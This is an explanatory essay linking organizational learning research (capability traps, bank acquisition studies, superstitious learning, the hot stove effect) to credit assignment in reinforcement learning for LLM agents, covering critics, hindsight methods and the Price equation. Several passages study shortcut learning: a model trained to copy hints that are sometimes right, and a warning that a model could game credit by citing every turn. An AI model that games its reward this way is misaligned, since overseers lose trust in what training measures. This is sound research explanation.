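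In their model, a plant's usable output is the work it completes, minus the defects it introduces, plus the defects it repairs. Defects come from underlying problems, such as a dull cutting tool, which keep producing them until someone fixes the cause. A manager short of output can have people work harder and repair more defects, which raises output right away. Or the manager can have people spend time finding and fixing the causes, which lowers output now but raises it later.

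Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spending 5 on maintenance and making one good unit in each of the other 35. If it stops maintaining its machines, output rises to 40 units. If neglect then lowers output per hour by 2 percent a week, the team still makes more than 35 units a week for seven weeks, then 34.7 in the eighth. Resuming maintenance at that point would cut output to about 30 units before the machines improved, so a manager who still needs 35 is likely to ask for even more hours of production. Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap, in which people meet today's target at the expense of the process they will need to meet tomorrow's. Short-term earnings targets can add to the pressure.

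The delay varies with the type of work. Repenning and Sterman cite an earlier finding that halving a process's defects often takes less than a year for a machine tool but several years for product development. That may help explain why the manufacturing programme succeeded and the product development programme failed, but two programmes are too few to be sure. The product engineers also lacked suitable computers and had to learn new software while working to a launch date.

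The managers instead blamed the failure on engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said they had no time. One engineer told the researchers, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." Psychologists have long found that people tend to explain others' behaviour by their character more than by their circumstances, and here the results seemed to confirm the managers' view. A manager who suspects slacking applies pressure. Workers respond by cutting maintenance and improvement work, which the manager may not notice, and output rises. The manager concludes they had been slacking all along. When output later falls, the manager blames poor discipline again and applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error.

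Choosing the short term isn't always a mistake, though. In *Why myopic policies persist?*, Rahmandad analysed a model in which a firm divides its resources between current production and the capabilities that would improve it. If early profits give the firm more to invest, or if rivals take its customers while it waits, the best share for capabilities falls, and in a competitive market it can reach zero. A bank that puts off training its deal team may have learned the wrong lesson, or it may have judged correctly that the benefits would come too late.

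Outcome-based training partly protects an agent from the trap. If the agent skips its tests to save time and the program then breaks at step 250, the final reward reflects the damage. There is also no manager pushing the agent to work faster at step 50 because output looks low. But the reward doesn't cover what happens after the attempt ends, so code that passes today earns full reward even if it is hard to maintain next year.

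### One advantage for every action

The simplest outcome-based training gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. In the earlier example, that advantage was +1.73 for the one attempt of four that passed. Suppose that attempt deleted a configuration file at step 90 and restored it at step 95. Training then makes the deletion more likely, by the same factor as the edit that fixed the bug. If a failing attempt found the faulty function but botched the repair, training makes finding that function less likely.

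This resembles the simulated organization that credited its last 30 moves, except that it credits the whole path. Zhang cites a setup for testing agents on real software bugs in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so one number would have to cover every turn and token in an attempt.

An agent can still learn from it, because over many attempts good actions appear in successes more often than bad ones do. But if an action raises the chance of passing from 45 to 55 percent, detecting the difference takes about 390 attempts with the action and 390 without it, as with the bank's two routines. Until then, training can reinforce mistakes that happened to occur in successful attempts, as well as harmless habits that often accompany a useful action. Most methods for assigning credit more finely try to estimate how the chance of success changed at each step.

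### Learned critics

A critic is a model trained to predict, from any point in an attempt, how much reward will follow. It plays the part of the simulated organization's table of estimates, but it can also produce a prediction for situations it has never seen. If $V(h_t)$ is its prediction given everything that has happened up to step $t$, the temporal-difference error for that step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

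Suppose an agent's chance of passing is 20 percent at the start, rises to 50 percent when it finds the faulty function, falls to 40 percent after a careless edit and reaches 100 percent when the final edit works. If the critic predicts these chances correctly and $\gamma = 1$, the three steps get credits of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. These add up to 0.8, the difference between the final result of 1 and the starting prediction of 0.2. If the agent instead finds the function and then ruins the program, the two steps get +0.3 and −0.5, so finding the function still earns credit even though the attempt fails.

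Critics are hard to train for this purpose. A critic as large as the agent takes a lot of memory, which is one reason group-relative training doesn't use one. More seriously, a critic can predict rewards fairly well overall and still be poor at telling which of two actions is better. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Outcomes to Steps* by stopping attempts partway, sampling several possible next actions and completing the task several times from each one. They checked how often an ordinary critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the measured results. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task and approached chance for the earliest third of decisions, where the agent most needs its help.

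Their own method, SCALE, adds a second prediction, the probability that the task will eventually succeed. This prediction influences training only to the extent that it is more accurate than always guessing the average success rate. On AppWorld's simulated errands, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 49.1 percent of tasks after training with SCALE, compared with 26.7 percent after training with an ordinary critic. When the researchers credited each action only with the immediate change in predicted success, not later ones, the score dropped to 31.1 percent.

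This seems to contradict Denrell and colleagues' finding that crediting one step back eventually worked best, but their organization could correct its estimates by returning to the same positions over 100 searches. A language agent's critic is always partly wrong, and looking only one step ahead makes the credit depend entirely on two of the critic's predictions. Looking further ahead bases the credit on more of what actually happened.

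### Judging steps in hindsight

Another approach starts from the result and works backwards. If an agent is known to have succeeded, some of its actions become more probable than they seemed beforehand, and those are the ones that probably helped. The hindsight ratio measures this:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation, success})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})}.$$

A ratio above 1 calls for more credit and a ratio below 1 for less.

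*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that estimates the ratio with the agent's own language model. After a successful attempt, the training software adds the outcome to the model's context and computes how probable the model now finds each action it took. The software divides each probability by the average over the attempt, which stands in for the probability without hindsight. The result adjusts the usual group-relative advantage.

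For a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld from 77.6 to 91.4 percent and on the online shop WebShop from 66.1 to 73.8 percent. But it corrects only part of the problem. The method multiplies the ratio by the attempt's return, which is zero for a failed attempt, so the ratio can't give that attempt's good steps more credit than its bad ones. In successful attempts, the software sets negative hindsight adjustments to zero, so mistakes get no extra credit but keep the attempt's positive advantage. The ratio also measures how plausible the model rates a step when given the outcome, much as a manager might judge every decision sensible after a profitable deal.

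Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, showed that the same ratio can be calculated without asking the model anything. By Bayes' rule,

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success after the step})}{P(\text{success before the step})}.$$

If one step raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio is 2.5, and if the next lowers it to 0.4, the ratio is 0.8. GraphHCA credits each step with the natural logarithm of its ratio, so the first gets +0.92 and the second gets −0.22. Together they get +0.69, the credit for going from 0.2 to 0.4. The chances of success don't depend on how this attempt ended, so a good step in a failed attempt can receive positive credit and an error in a successful one can receive negative credit.

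To estimate those chances, the software merges all eight attempts at a task into one map, treating identical situations as the same point. The goal has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. Every other point gets 0.95 times the average value of the points that followed it, weighted by how often the attempts went there. Value again passes back from the goal, but this method averages over what the agent did, whereas Denrell and colleagues' rule took the best option. Averaging gives less value to a situation from which one attempt in eight succeeded by luck than to one from which most attempts succeed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging led to 95.7 percent success on ALFWorld, compared with 90.1 percent for taking the best observed continuation.

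The formula is exact only if the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and if the chance of success depends on the situation alone and not, for instance, on how many steps remain before a time limit. The method also requires attempts to pass through the same situations, because a situation that occurs only once gets no step-level credit. Attempts often share situations in a simulated house with a few rooms. But two software agents that have each made 50 edits to a repository will almost never have produced identical files, so on such tasks the method would mostly fall back on one advantage for the whole attempt.

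### Mixing the two kinds of credit

Credit for the whole attempt is crude but rests on the actual result, while credit for single steps is finer but often rests on few comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method, GACA, that varies the mix from step to step:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{\text{attempt}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\; 1).$$

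The step advantage compares what followed when several attempts reached the same observation. The number $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's response was relative to the average response in that attempt, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The idea is that a surprising response is more likely to mark a real choice between different actions.

Suppose an attempt has an advantage of +1.73, but one of its steps has a step advantage of −1. If the response was as surprising as average, $c_t = 1$ and $\lambda_t = 0.75$, so the step gets $0.25 \times 1.73 - 0.75 = -0.32$ and becomes less likely despite the success. If the response was routine, with $c_t = 0.4$, the step gets +0.09. If the response was twice as surprising as average, only the step advantage counts, so the step gets −1.

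With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9 percent on ALFWorld. The best fixed mix reached 93.1 percent, and shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered the result to 88.5 percent. These controls suggest that it matters which steps get which mix. The main scores are probably somewhat inflated, since they come from a single training run per model and, at least for the smaller model on ALFWorld, from the best of its regular evaluations. Surprise also doesn't always track importance, because an agent can be fully confident in a disastrous mistake.

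The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. HCAPO's scores for the smaller model come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as the other papers report it | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues report it | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
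| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| SCALE | 93.4 | 97.4 | 78.1 | 83.8 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

The gains on ALFWorld are large whichever baseline one uses, but those on WebShop are less certain because the two reported scores for ordinary group-relative training of the 7-billion-parameter model differ by more than nine points, and HCAPO's result lies between them. The differences among the bottom three rows are too small to rank the methods, which the researchers trained and tested under different conditions.

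### From fifty steps to a month

These tasks are short. ALFWorld attempts can last at most 50 steps, and WebShop attempts could last at most 15 in GACA's experiments. Agents trained with SCALE averaged about 19 steps in ALFWorld and 7 in WebShop, compared with 300 for the example software agent. An agent that took one action a minute for 20 eight-hour working days would take 9,600 actions, about 500 times the ALFWorld average.

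Some of the methods would need changes even at 300 steps. GraphHCA multiplies value by 0.95 for every step back from the goal and treats anything below 0.01 as 0.01. All situations 90 or more steps from the goal would therefore have the same minimum value, and the steps between them would get no credit. A discount closer to 1 would fix this, but not the shortage of repeated situations or the critics' weakness far from the end.

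*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer search tasks and matches steps more loosely. When the agent's context fills up, it writes a summary that cites the earlier turns it considers important. Training software then matches searches from different attempts that found largely the same documents. A cited search gets extra credit if it appears only in successful attempts and extra blame if it appears only in failed ones. If it appears in both, it keeps the ordinary advantage. Without this check, the researchers warn, a model could learn to cite every turn.

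On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer, the method beat the best competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test had 83 questions, so those leads are about seven and five questions.

More data of the same kind may not be enough, because a record of an agent's actions may not show whether an action helped. Zhang proves this with a small example. To illustrate, suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its attempts, depending on something that the log doesn't show, and every attempt passes. The log would be the same whether restarting rescued every attempt in which the agent did it or would have ruined every attempt in which the agent didn't.

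The reliable way to measure an action's effect is to restore the exact situation before it, try both alternatives and compare the results. Developers can restart an agent this way if they restore everything that matters, including anything missing from the log. But detecting a difference between success rates of 45 and 55 percent at each step of a single 300-step attempt would take about 780 continuations per step, or 234,000 in total.

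## Credit for actions that did not cause the result

A learner that can't run such experiments has to judge actions by the results that happened to follow them. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that this can lead a learner to repeat actions that didn't cause the result. He dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, whatever the birds were doing. The pigeons came to repeat what they had been doing the first few times food arrived, such as walking in circles or pecking at one part of the cage. Zollo recounts the experiment and notes that a later one with people partly confirmed the finding.

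Organizations can be just as confidently wrong about what caused a result. Levitt and March say this superstitious learning often arises when success hardly depends on what the organization does. In a boom, a bank does well with almost any routine, so it becomes committed to the ones it happened to have. In a deep recession, no routine works, and the bank may drop good ones. Group-relative training protects agents from both errors because a task adds nothing to the update when all attempts pass or all fail.

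### Not knowing the cause and not knowing the result

A bank's managers can know exactly what an acquisition earned and still not know why. Zollo calls this causal ambiguity, and the carmaker's managers who blamed their workers had the same problem. He distinguishes it from outcome ambiguity, in which managers can't tell whether the acquisition went well. He argues that managers in that position treat the number of deals they have done as evidence of their skill, whether or not any of those deals made money.

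The result can be a confidence trap, in which confidence grows faster with experience than competence does. Competence here means understanding which decisions lead to which results, and a bank can carry out a procedure smoothly without it. Banc One, for example, had moved many acquired banks onto its own computer systems. It then bought a Colorado bank that was halfway through a move to new systems, and tried to complete that move and the conversion to Banc One's systems at the same time. A long period of instability followed.

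Intel does the opposite, which Zollo calls humble learning. When the company builds a new chip factory, it copies an existing one down to the colour of the walls, because its managers aren't sure what produces the high yields.

### What the banks' managers believed

Zollo began by interviewing 45 decision-makers at 12 banks. In 1996, he sent a survey to the 250 largest US bank holding companies. Seventy had made no acquisition since 1985, and 16 were taken over during the survey. Of the other 164, 51 replied, and 29 of those supplied data on the 167 deals he analysed.

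At each bank, one senior manager listed its acquisitions and rated each from −2 ("many problems") to +2 ("great"). Zollo counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a success. For each deal, he compared the fraction of the bank's earlier deals rated as successes with the bank's stock return over the 36 months after the new deal, relative to similar companies. On average, the banks' returns were 13 percentage points lower than those companies' returns.

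The managers' ratings of deals were almost unrelated to these 36-month returns, with a correlation of 0.063 that Zollo could not distinguish from zero. This may be partly because the returns are a poor measure of a deal's success. Researchers disagree about how to measure success, and *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) questions the widespread use of share-price reactions to deal announcements.

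The table gives the main results of two regressions, which also controlled for factors such as the two banks' sizes. "Variety" is how much the acquired banks differed in profitability before they were bought. "Written procedures" is the number of checklists, manuals, planning models and similar tools the buyer had developed for acquisitions.

| Variable | Without interactions | With interactions |
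|---|---|---|
| Perceived past success | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Number of earlier deals | +0.04 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Variety of earlier deals | +0.10 | −0.05 (n.s.) |
| Written procedures | +0.10 | +0.02 (n.s.) |
| Past success × number of deals | | −0.18 |
| Past success × variety | | +0.14 |
| Past success × written procedures | | +0.19 |

*n.s.: not significant at the 5 percent level.*

The variables in the table are in standard deviations, and the coefficients are changes in the 36-month return. In the simpler regression, a bank whose perceived success rate was one standard deviation (38 percentage points) higher earned 21 points less on its next deal. With the interactions, the change in return for each standard deviation of perceived success is

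$$-0.14 - 0.18\,E + 0.14\,V + 0.19\,W,$$

where $E$, $V$ and $W$ are how many standard deviations the bank is above average in experience, variety and written procedures. For a bank that is average in all three, the change is −14 points. For one with about 21 earlier deals instead of the average 11, it is −32 points, so more experience goes with a stronger negative relation.

Written procedures seem to help. For a bank with average experience and eight or nine such tools, instead of the average five, the change is +5 points. Zollo concludes that banks with this many tools escape the trap, but that holds only if their experience is average. For a bank one standard deviation above average in both experience and written procedures, the change is still −13 points, and banks with more experience tended to have more written procedures in his data.

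Zollo suggests that writing a manual forces managers to spell out which actions they think lead to which results, and so exposes hidden assumptions. Varied deals give managers examples that contradict their theories, making them less inclined to assume that the next deal will be like the last.

### Other ways to explain the banks' results

Regression to the mean alone doesn't explain Zollo's finding that banks with better-rated records did worse than other banks. A bank with an unusually good record has probably been lucky and will probably do less well next time. Suppose two banks both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and luck has given one a record of 80 percent and the other a record of 20 percent. Each has a 50 percent chance of success on its next deal, so we would expect the lucky bank to do worse than before, but no worse than the unlucky one. Highly rated deals also hadn't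 earned noticeably higher returns in the first place.

Another possibility is that banks unhappy with their past deals looked harder for improvements. Zollo argues that neither alternative explains why the negative relation strengthens with experience. This is weaker support than it seems, because any relation between ratings and later returns would show up more clearly among experienced banks, whatever its cause. Their success rates are more precise, since a manager who changes one rating moves a rate based on 20 deals by 5 points and a rate based on four deals by 25.

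The timing of the survey is a bigger problem, because managers gave all their ratings in 1996, when they already knew how well many of the later deals were going. A manager disappointed by recent acquisitions might have rated the earlier ones more highly in comparison, which would produce the same negative relation without any overconfidence. The 36-month periods also overlap for banks that bought often, so the 167 deals provide less evidence than 167 independent results would. The study gives good reason to distrust managers' ratings of their own acquisitions, but its explanation, that misplaced confidence made later deals worse, is plausible but unproven.

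### Does acquisition experience help?

The number of earlier deals had no clear effect by itself in Zollo's data. *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* (Haleblian and Finkelstein, 1999) found a U-shaped relation across 449 acquisitions, with buyers who had very little or a great deal of experience doing better than those in between. Buyers also did better when a target resembled their earlier ones. A common reading is that beginners have no lessons to misapply, buyers with a few deals apply the lessons from them too widely, and very experienced buyers have learned when such lessons fit.

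The tobacco company Philip Morris is an example of the middle stage. After successfully taking over Miller Brewing, it bought the soft-drink maker 7-Up and used the same integration and marketing strategies. It lost $25 million and sold the business. The right-hand side of the U could, however, reflect selection instead of learning. Firms that are bad at acquisitions may stop making them, so those that make many may have been good at it from the start.

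Langosch and Tumlinson, in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, combined 89 studies covering 83,132 deals. The average correlation between experience and performance was 0.03 after controlling for other factors, so experience accounted for about a tenth of one percent of the variation. In studies that measured performance by share prices, the correlation was 0.01 and not statistically significant. When managers assessed performance themselves, it was 0.13. Langosch and Tumlinson suggest that insiders can see benefits that investors can't. But the same pattern would appear if experienced managers thought more highly of their own deals, and the correlations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

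### The Price equation

A policy update involves no opinion of past performance that could become inflated. The grader also decides what counts as success, although it can be wrong. It is still unclear which actions caused the result, and the effect of this ambiguity on training can be described exactly with mathematics.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies how traits change during training. A trait can be anything measurable about an attempt, such as whether the agent lists the files in a folder before it finishes. Let $s_t$ be an attempt's trait score at training step $t$, for example 1 if the agent lists the files and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average of $s_t$ over all possible attempts, weighted by their probability under the policy. Let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an attempt's probability, so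 $\omega_t = 1.1$ means the attempt becomes 10 percent more likely.

After the update, the average of any quantity equals its old average with each attempt weighted by $\omega_t$. If $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average under the old policy, the change in the trait level is therefore

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}[s_t].$$

Writing $s_{t+1}$ as $s_t + \Delta s_t$ gives

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s_t] - \mathbb{E}[s_t] + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t].$$

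Probabilities still have to add up to 1 after the update, so the average of $\omega_t$ is 1. The first two terms are then the covariance of $\omega_t$ and $s_t$, and

$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega_t \Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}.$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. The selection term is positive if the update raises the probability of attempts with the trait relative to attempts without it. The transmission term measures how the update changes the score of the same attempt. It is zero for traits visible in the attempt's record, such as whether it includes a file listing, because the same record gets the same score whichever version of the model produced it. It can be nonzero for traits inside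 the model, because the update can change how the model responds internally to the same text.

The equation is true by definition for any update, so no experiment can refute it. It is useful because it shows that the spread of a trait depends on whether attempts with the trait gain probability, regardless of whether the trait caused their success. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads or shrinks this way, without the reward targeting it, a hitchhiker trait. They compare it to the floppy ears and curled tails that appeared in silver foxes after the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness.

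### A harmless habit that spreads

Suppose an agent lists the files in half of its attempts at a task. It succeeds in 60 percent of the attempts with the habit and 40 percent of those without it, or 50 percent overall. With a reward $r$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r, s) = 0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.05.$$

If an update multiplies the probability of each successful attempt by 1.1 and of each failed attempt by 0.9, the habit's share of attempts rises from 50 to 51 percent.

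The habit may still have no effect on success. Suppose the agent works carefully in half of its attempts and carelessly in the rest. It succeeds in 70 percent of careful attempts and 30 percent of careless ones, whether or not it lists the files, but it happens to list them in 75 percent of careful attempts and 25 percent of careless ones. The success rate with the habit is then $0.75 \times 70 + 0.25 \times 30 = 60$ percent, and without it 40 percent, as above. If training keeps reweighting attempts by their rewards until nearly all are careful, the habit ends up in about 75 percent of them. At that point its covariance with the reward is zero, so training stops making the habit more common but does not push it back down.

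In a small sample, chance can add to or subtract from the real covariance between a habit and success. If the two are unrelated and each occurs half the time, the covariance measured in $n$ attempts typically differs from zero by about $0.25/\sqrt{n}$. In a batch of 160 attempts, that is 0.02, and over many batches these errors tend to cancel out, while a steady covariance of 0.05 keeps adding up. For a bank with seven results, the typical error is 0.09, almost twice the covariance in the example. The bank's superstitions will therefore mostly come from chance, while the agent's will more often come from habits that really do accompany success.

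Soubki and colleagues simulated such a case with a policy simple enough to calculate exactly. The simulation had 512 tasks with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Actions could also have a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 group-relative updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not appear.

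### Comparing attempts at the same task

Group-relative training removes the misleading covariance caused by differences in task difficulty. Suppose an agent lists the files in 80 percent of its attempts at easy tasks and 20 percent of its attempts at hard tasks, and its success rates are also 80 percent and 20 percent. Within each kind of task, listing the files is unrelated to success. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, however, attempts that list the files succeed 68 percent of the time and attempts that don't succeed 32 percent of the time, which gives a covariance of 0.09. Subtracting each task's own success rate from its rewards brings the covariance to zero.

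That correction doesn't help with the careful and careless attempts, because they are attempts at the same task. Subtracting the task's success rate lowers every reward by 0.5, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so it stays at 0.05. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, also 0.5, doubles the covariance to 0.10. Likewise, a bank that compares only acquisitions of similar size in similar markets can't separate the effect of a checklist from that of the thorough managers who tend to use it.

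### Hints that are sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues also tested a real language model, with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right and trained three models in each condition, with different random seeds. They updated each model 100 times, each time using eight answers to each of 16 new questions, for a total of 12,800 answers.

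To measure how far a model followed hints, they gave it 512 test questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They then checked how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer.

| Accuracy of training hints | Models that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
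| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The sums of the selection terms over training closely matched the measured changes, with average differences below 0.016 at the end. Unlike a harmless habit such as listing files, however, following hints can itself raise rewards. A model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets 25 percent right by guessing and 50 percent by copying hints that are right half the time. Copying took hold only in the conditions where it beat guessing. The hint experiment therefore shows that training can reinforce an unintended shortcut, but the simulation is better evidence that a trait can spread without causing higher rewards.

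The experiment also shows how much can depend on chance. Only one of the three models trained with hints that were 50 percent accurate learned to copy them. It received about half the reward it could have, since models trained without hints learned to answer 99 percent of the questions. With three models per condition, the experiment can't reliably estimate how often this happens, or show whether models are more likely to copy hints that are 90 percent accurate than hints that are 75 percent accurate.

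In a further experiment, researchers tracked 15 internal features, or patterns of activity, in a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on maths word problems. At the start, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively and five had almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the positive features generally rose and the negative ones fell, while the neutral ones stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

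For this test, the researchers froze the part of the network that produced the features, which kept the transmission term at zero. When they let the whole network change, transmission became important for the positively correlated features. Over the first three updates, selection raised the level of one of these features by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature became less active overall even though training favoured the answers in which it had been strong.

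### Forecasting which behaviours will spread

The Price equation explains a change only after it has happened, because $\omega_t$ depends on the updated model. Forecasting a whole training run requires further assumptions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts made just before reinforcement learning began on a language model with 501 billion parameters.

The method takes two measurements from a few dozen groups of attempts. One is the share $\pi$ of attempts that contain a behaviour. The other is its selective advantage $g$, which is how many standard deviations higher the rewards of attempts with the behaviour are than those of other attempts in the same group. If $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, the forecast is

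$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2 c\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $c$ is a constant for the training recipe that Reflection AI fitted on one completed run and then reused. A behaviour spreads if $g$ is positive, shrinks if it is negative and stays put if it is near zero.

For the file-listing habit, the gap in success rates is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so $g = 0.4$. At a share of 50 percent, the habit's log-odds grow at a rate of $0.2c$. At a share of 1 percent and with the same advantage, they would grow about 25 times more slowly, because training would have few attempts with the habit to reinforce. Good behaviours that are rare are also reinforced slowly. The Beam model rarely declined to answer questions whose answers it didn't know, so Reflection AI first trained it on examples of declining, to give reinforcement learning more such responses to reinforce.

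The largest test of this approach was on rewards rather than behaviours, using a related equation which predicts that a reward rises in proportion to how much it varies within groups. Across 318 training runs, the equation's predictions for each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor, the success rate the model could reach with several tries per task. In a separate test, the equation for behaviours correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI also used behaviour forecasts to design changes that reduced unnecessary formatting and template-like answers, but it gives no overall accuracy figure for those forecasts. The evidence for forecasting behaviours is therefore weaker than the 318 runs might suggest.

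### What randomized interventions would add

All these forecasts rest on correlations. An intervention changes a behaviour directly and keeps everything else the same. The zoologist Malte Andersson intervened on the tails of long-tailed widowbirds, trimming those of some males and gluing extra feathers onto those of others. Males with lengthened tails attracted more mates, while those with shortened tails held their territories just as long. The experiment shows that long tails cause mating success, which observing untreated birds could not have established because males with long tails might also have been healthier. Soubki and colleagues nevertheless cite the birds as a case in which the trait only accompanies fitness.

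Developers could test the file-listing habit in the same way, by forcing it in a random half of attempts and blocking it in the rest. Both halves would then have the same share of careful attempts and succeed 50 percent of the time, so the habit's apparent 20-point advantage would disappear. By the formula used earlier for the bank's two routines, detecting a true difference between 60 and 40 percent takes about 94 attempts in each half, or 188 in all. That is not much more than one training batch, but the example bank would need 188 years to make that many acquisitions.

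Such a test shows whether a behaviour earns its reward, but not whether training will reinforce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this when they compared the two kinds of evidence in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They used a reward model, which scores answers during training, and a small language model trained on its scores. They made eight versions of the reward model that scored headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources higher or lower than before, and a placebo version retrained with no intended change. They fixed their forecasts in advance, then carried out 54 training runs starting from six partly trained language models.

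One forecast used the covariance between a feature and the change in an answer's score. For the other, the researchers deleted the feature from an answer, kept every other character and measured how far the score fell. They compared both forecasts with what happened over 200 updates, leaving out two altered reward models under which answers became extremely long. Both forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases that had a consistent prediction. For headers, list markers and length, the covariance explained 82 percent of the size of the changes, while the deletions explained only 50 percent.

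Nearly all of the gap came from length, where the covariance explained 84 percent and the deletions 7 percent. Longer answers tended to contain more headers, so a reward model that favoured headers also favoured longer answers. The researchers could not delete length while keeping everything else, so they could not measure its value directly. When they added the drop in score from deleting a random sentence, the deletion forecast explained 73 percent. Much of the covariance's advantage therefore comes from including influences that nobody has thought to test or can test separately.

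Testing features one at a time can also mislead. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. A developer who tested only the list markers would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

An intervention is most useful for deciding what to do about a behaviour that is spreading. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty $\lambda s$ from the reward of any attempt that shows an unwanted trait. For the file-listing habit,

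$$\operatorname{Cov}(r - \lambda s,\, s) = 0.05 - 0.25\lambda,$$

so a penalty of 0.2 stops the spread and a larger one reverses it. The same calculation would apply if listing the files really did raise the success rate from 40 to 60 percent, but then the penalty would suppress something useful. The randomized test tells the developer which of the two cases applies.

A bank can't assign acquisitions at random, but it can randomize parts of how it integrates a company it has bought. If it buys a competitor with 60 branches, it can introduce a new training programme in 30 randomly chosen branches and compare how many customers leave those branches with how many leave the other 30. That would give it evidence about the programme within months, though not about whether it should have bought the competitor.

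## How early results narrow what is tried later

Firms and agents usually do more of whatever has worked so far, so their past results determine what they get evidence about next. If the example bank's first purchase in another state goes badly and it never buys there again, it won't find out whether that deal was typical or unlucky. By contrast, a bank that tests a programme in randomly chosen branches gets evidence about how branches do with and without it.

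### The hot stove effect

Any process that repeats successful actions tends to reject options that look worse at first than they really are. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) describe this bias in people and organizations. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, even a cold one.

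A simple learner shows how this happens. It can choose a safe option that always pays 0, or a risky one whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. It starts with the risky option, and its estimate after $n$ tries is the average payoff so far:

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + \frac{r_n - E_{n-1}}{n},$$

where $r_n$ is the latest payoff. It keeps choosing the risky option as long as the estimate is above 0.

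The risky option is better, but 31 percent of learners get a negative first payoff from it and switch to the safe option. On average, they believe the risky option pays −0.64, and they never correct this estimate because they see no more of its payoffs. Learners whose first payoff was unusually high also misjudge the option, but they keep choosing it, so later payoffs bring their estimates down. Some learners start well but switch after a bad run. In all, about 47 percent of learners permanently abandon the better option.

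If the risky option also paid 0 on average, every one of these learners would eventually drop it, and an observer might conclude that they were cautious, even though none of them dislikes risk. *Organizational Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2008) makes a related point about firms. A model in which firms simply avoid activities that have gone badly can produce the link between performance and risk taking that researchers usually explain by saying that performance changes a firm's appetite for risk.

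New options suffer as well as risky ones, because their first results often come before anyone has had practice with them.

Learning more slowly reduces the bias. If the learner waits for four payoffs before judging, it then drops the better option only 16 percent of the time, and if it waits for 16, only 2 percent. But Denrell and March point out that slower learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. If the risky option's mean were −0.5, the learner would lose an average of 2 over four tries, compared with 0.5 over one.

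### Trying an option less often

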